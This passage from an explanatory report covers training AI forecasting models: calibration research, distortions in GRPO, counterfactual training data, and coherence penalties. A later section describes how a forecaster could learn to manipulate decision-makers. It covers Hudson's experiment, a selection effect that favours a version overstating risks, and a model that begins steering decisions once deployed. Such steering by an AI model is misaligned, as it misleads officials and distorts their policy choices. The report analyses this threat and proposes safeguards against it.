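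Training has improved forecasts modestly. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from Polymarket, having it search for news and forecast on several dates before each event. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one test and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. Spreading the probability evenly would score 0.771 and 0.680. These scores are higher than the ministry's because they add up the errors over every possible answer. Swapping the evidence between the original and trained models showed that training had improved both the search for evidence and the use of it.

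Afifi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model on 2,113 closed questions and cut its calibration error by 31%. On 265 new questions, it nearly tied Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 0.254 against 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The researchers had picked questions on which the market was undecided, and withheld the market price. They also cite earlier work in which Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a model that matched OpenAI's o1 in accuracy with half its calibration error, and Jeen and colleagues (2026) trained one that scored slightly above Gemini 3 Pro.

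One step in the standard version of GRPO, the most common training method, can distort the probabilities a model learns to report. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times and the developer compares each answer's score with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the spread of the scores. Ye and colleagues show that this division pushes the model towards giving outcome k a probability proportional to q(k) / σ(k), where q(k) is the true chance of k and σ(k) is the spread of the scores the model's answers would get if k happened.

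Suppose the true risk is 22% and the model's answers cluster around 22%. Moving an answer by one point changes its Brier score about 3.5 times as much if the hospitals are overloaded as if they cope, so σ is 3.5 times as large for overload. Dividing by σ gives weights of 0.22 / 3.5 = 0.06 for overload and 0.78 for coping, which moves the target to about 7%. As the answers move towards 7%, the target falls further. Ye and colleagues left out the division and got better Brier scores, but the model's top answer was right about as often either way, so a developer who checked only how often it was right would miss the problem.

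Single outcomes are also a noisy training signal. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. The correct probability is one in six, but whenever a six comes up, training rewards a model more for having said 100%. Levy trained on market prices instead, and a very small model ended up closer to those prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes using prices instead of outcomes as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance. It also warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise whatever happened.

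None of this directly teaches a model about branches that didn't happen. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) makes the general point that models learn only from outcomes under the condition that occurred. Training on conditional questions whose condition came true doesn't solve this problem. On the earlier record of 1,000 winters, a model rewarded for accuracy would learn to answer 35% for the broad policy instead of the correct 22%, and training it on market prices for conditional questions would produce the same error.

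### Training on simulations and experiments

A simulator can supply the missing outcomes. The developer runs all three policies from the same starting point and scores the forecast for each, so a model that reports 99% for the broad campaign gets a worse score. The model gains nothing by steering the decision, because the simulator runs every branch regardless. The repeated replays that Lee and colleagues propose for testing would also fix Levy's die problem, because the model could learn from a frequency, such as 22%, instead of a single yes or no.

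The model may learn assumptions that hold only in the simulator. If boosters always work within a week in the simulated winters, the model's advice will assume they do in real ones. Training on several simulators with different assumptions should help, as should testing the model on one not used in training. Nobody seems to have published a forecaster trained on the altered branches of Lee and colleagues' games or on anything like them.

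Experiments on real people avoid the simulator's errors. Because they assign treatments at random, a model trained on them learns interventional conditionals. Kolluri and colleagues used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in social science experiments. When they trained a model on some of a study's conditions, its predictions for the remaining conditions improved by 71%. This is close to the ministry's task of predicting the results of an untried policy from the results of policies already tried.

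Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with clinical trials in *DeepImagine*. They trained a model to predict the result for one group in a trial from the result for another group that received a different treatment, with the eligibility rules and outcome measure unchanged. To forecast a new trial, their system starts from an old one and changes one feature at a time until the two match. It predicted trial outcomes substantially better than general-purpose models.

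The paper calls each step a "counterfactual" as a description of the procedure, not in the formal sense used in causal inference. Some steps, such as switching from one outcome measure to another, aren't interventions. Part of the training data was synthetic. GPT-5 wrote the explanations for the real results after seeing them, so they may be rationalisations of the kind the survey warns about.

Researchers have trained models on the outcomes of interventions, but only for survey responses and medical trials. No published system seems to have learned to give probabilities for both branches of a government policy decision. The experiments available for training are mostly small and short, and rarely capture effects that appear only at national scale. For example, if most people in a region get a booster, the virus spreads less and even the unvaccinated benefit, but a trial that offers boosters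 to one person in a hundred can't measure that benefit.

### Training on coherence

A developer can also penalise contradictions between a forecaster's probabilities without knowing any outcomes. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a penalty equal to the gambler's largest guaranteed profit per pound staked, which is zero only if the probabilities are consistent. In the earlier example, the gambler was certain to make £8 from three £100 bets, so the penalty would be about 2.7p per pound.

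Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured this guaranteed profit for forecasts about share returns and found substantial incoherence. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase it tenfold. Ordinary training on outcomes helps a little. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that such training reduced one measure of contradiction by 15% and another by 4%, but the model got worse at keeping an event's probability consistent with that of its opposite.

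Because the coherence penalty needs no outcomes, a developer can apply it to branches that never happen, but it hardly restricts the forecasts for those branches. The laws of probability don't link the risk under one policy to the risk under another, so "99% if broad, 99% if targeted, 95% if neither" contains no contradiction. The penalty would therefore miss this lie, though it can catch a careless forecaster.

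### How a model could learn to steer

*Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models on real events and describes their outcomes as "independent of the model". That is a fair assumption for closed questions, because a model can't change the result of last year's election. It also holds reasonably well for *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains models on live questions, because national leaders aren't waiting for its predictions. The system generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the models' predictions and rewards the models once the answers are known. If ministers did read the predictions, the same training loop would reward a model for any effect it had on their decisions.

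Hudson tested this in a small artificial world with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker tended to pick the actions with the best predicted outcomes. Training rewarded the model for accuracy on the chosen action, including any accuracy it gained by changing the choice. The model became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With joint scoring, both accuracy and results kept rising.

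This experiment made manipulation as easy as possible to learn because the training calculation ran directly through the decision. Ordinary training doesn't do that, but Hudson lists other ways a forecaster could learn to manipulate, including competition between suppliers. Suppose a developer tries two versions of a forecaster at 50 agencies each, all with the ministry's three options and true risks, and keeps the one with the better average score. If one version happens to overstate the risks of action, it will average 0.05 against the honest version's 0.17, and the developer will keep it even though no one intended to train a manipulator. A model could also learn to aim for good scores from historical data alone, then start influencing decisions once its forecasts are used to make them.

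The results from 2025 and 2026 contain no case of a deployed forecaster doing this, but few forecasters would have had the chance, and a ministry would struggle to notice if one did.

### Separating the forecaster from the adviser

The simplest protection is to withhold any reward based on outcomes that the forecaster's advice could have affected. The ministry can still score the winter forecasts to decide whether to trust the system, but the developer shouldn't use those scores for training or to choose between versions. Contracts need the same rule, because a bonus for accurate forecasts on adopted policies would give the supplier the same incentive that the rule removes from training.

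A version of this worked imperfectly in Hudson's artificial world. After a model had learned to manipulate, cutting the link between its reward and the decision reduced the manipulation. Joint scoring with two differing forecasts reduced it faster and further. It therefore makes sense to start with a model that has never been rewarded for influencing decisions, instead of trying to correct one that has.

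Separating forecasting from advising also helps. The forecaster gives the risk under each policy without recommending one or knowing what ministers prefer. A separate adviser, which could be an official, applies the 17-point cost and writes the briefing. The developer of an AI adviser can train it on invented cases in which the right choice follows from the figures. The developer should not reward it for forecast accuracy, because that would give it the same incentive to recommend predictable policies. A forecaster could still steer the decision through its numbers, so the limits on its reward still matter most.

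Sealed forecasts would let the ministry recover some of the lost training data. A copy of the forecaster records its probabilities for every option, and nobody reads them until ministers have chosen. Those probabilities can't affect the choice, so an ordinary Brier score rewards honesty about any option that ministers might pick. However, it rewards the observational conditional, which is the probability of an outcome given that ministers chose the option. This can differ from the option's effect if ministers chose it based on information the forecaster lacked. The ministry would therefore have to condition the forecasts on what ministers knew, or use only decisions made by lottery.

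Even without sealed forecasts, the ministry loses little by keeping its own decisions out of training, because those decisions produce only one outcome a year, for one policy. A simulator can score all three policies in a thousand different winters.
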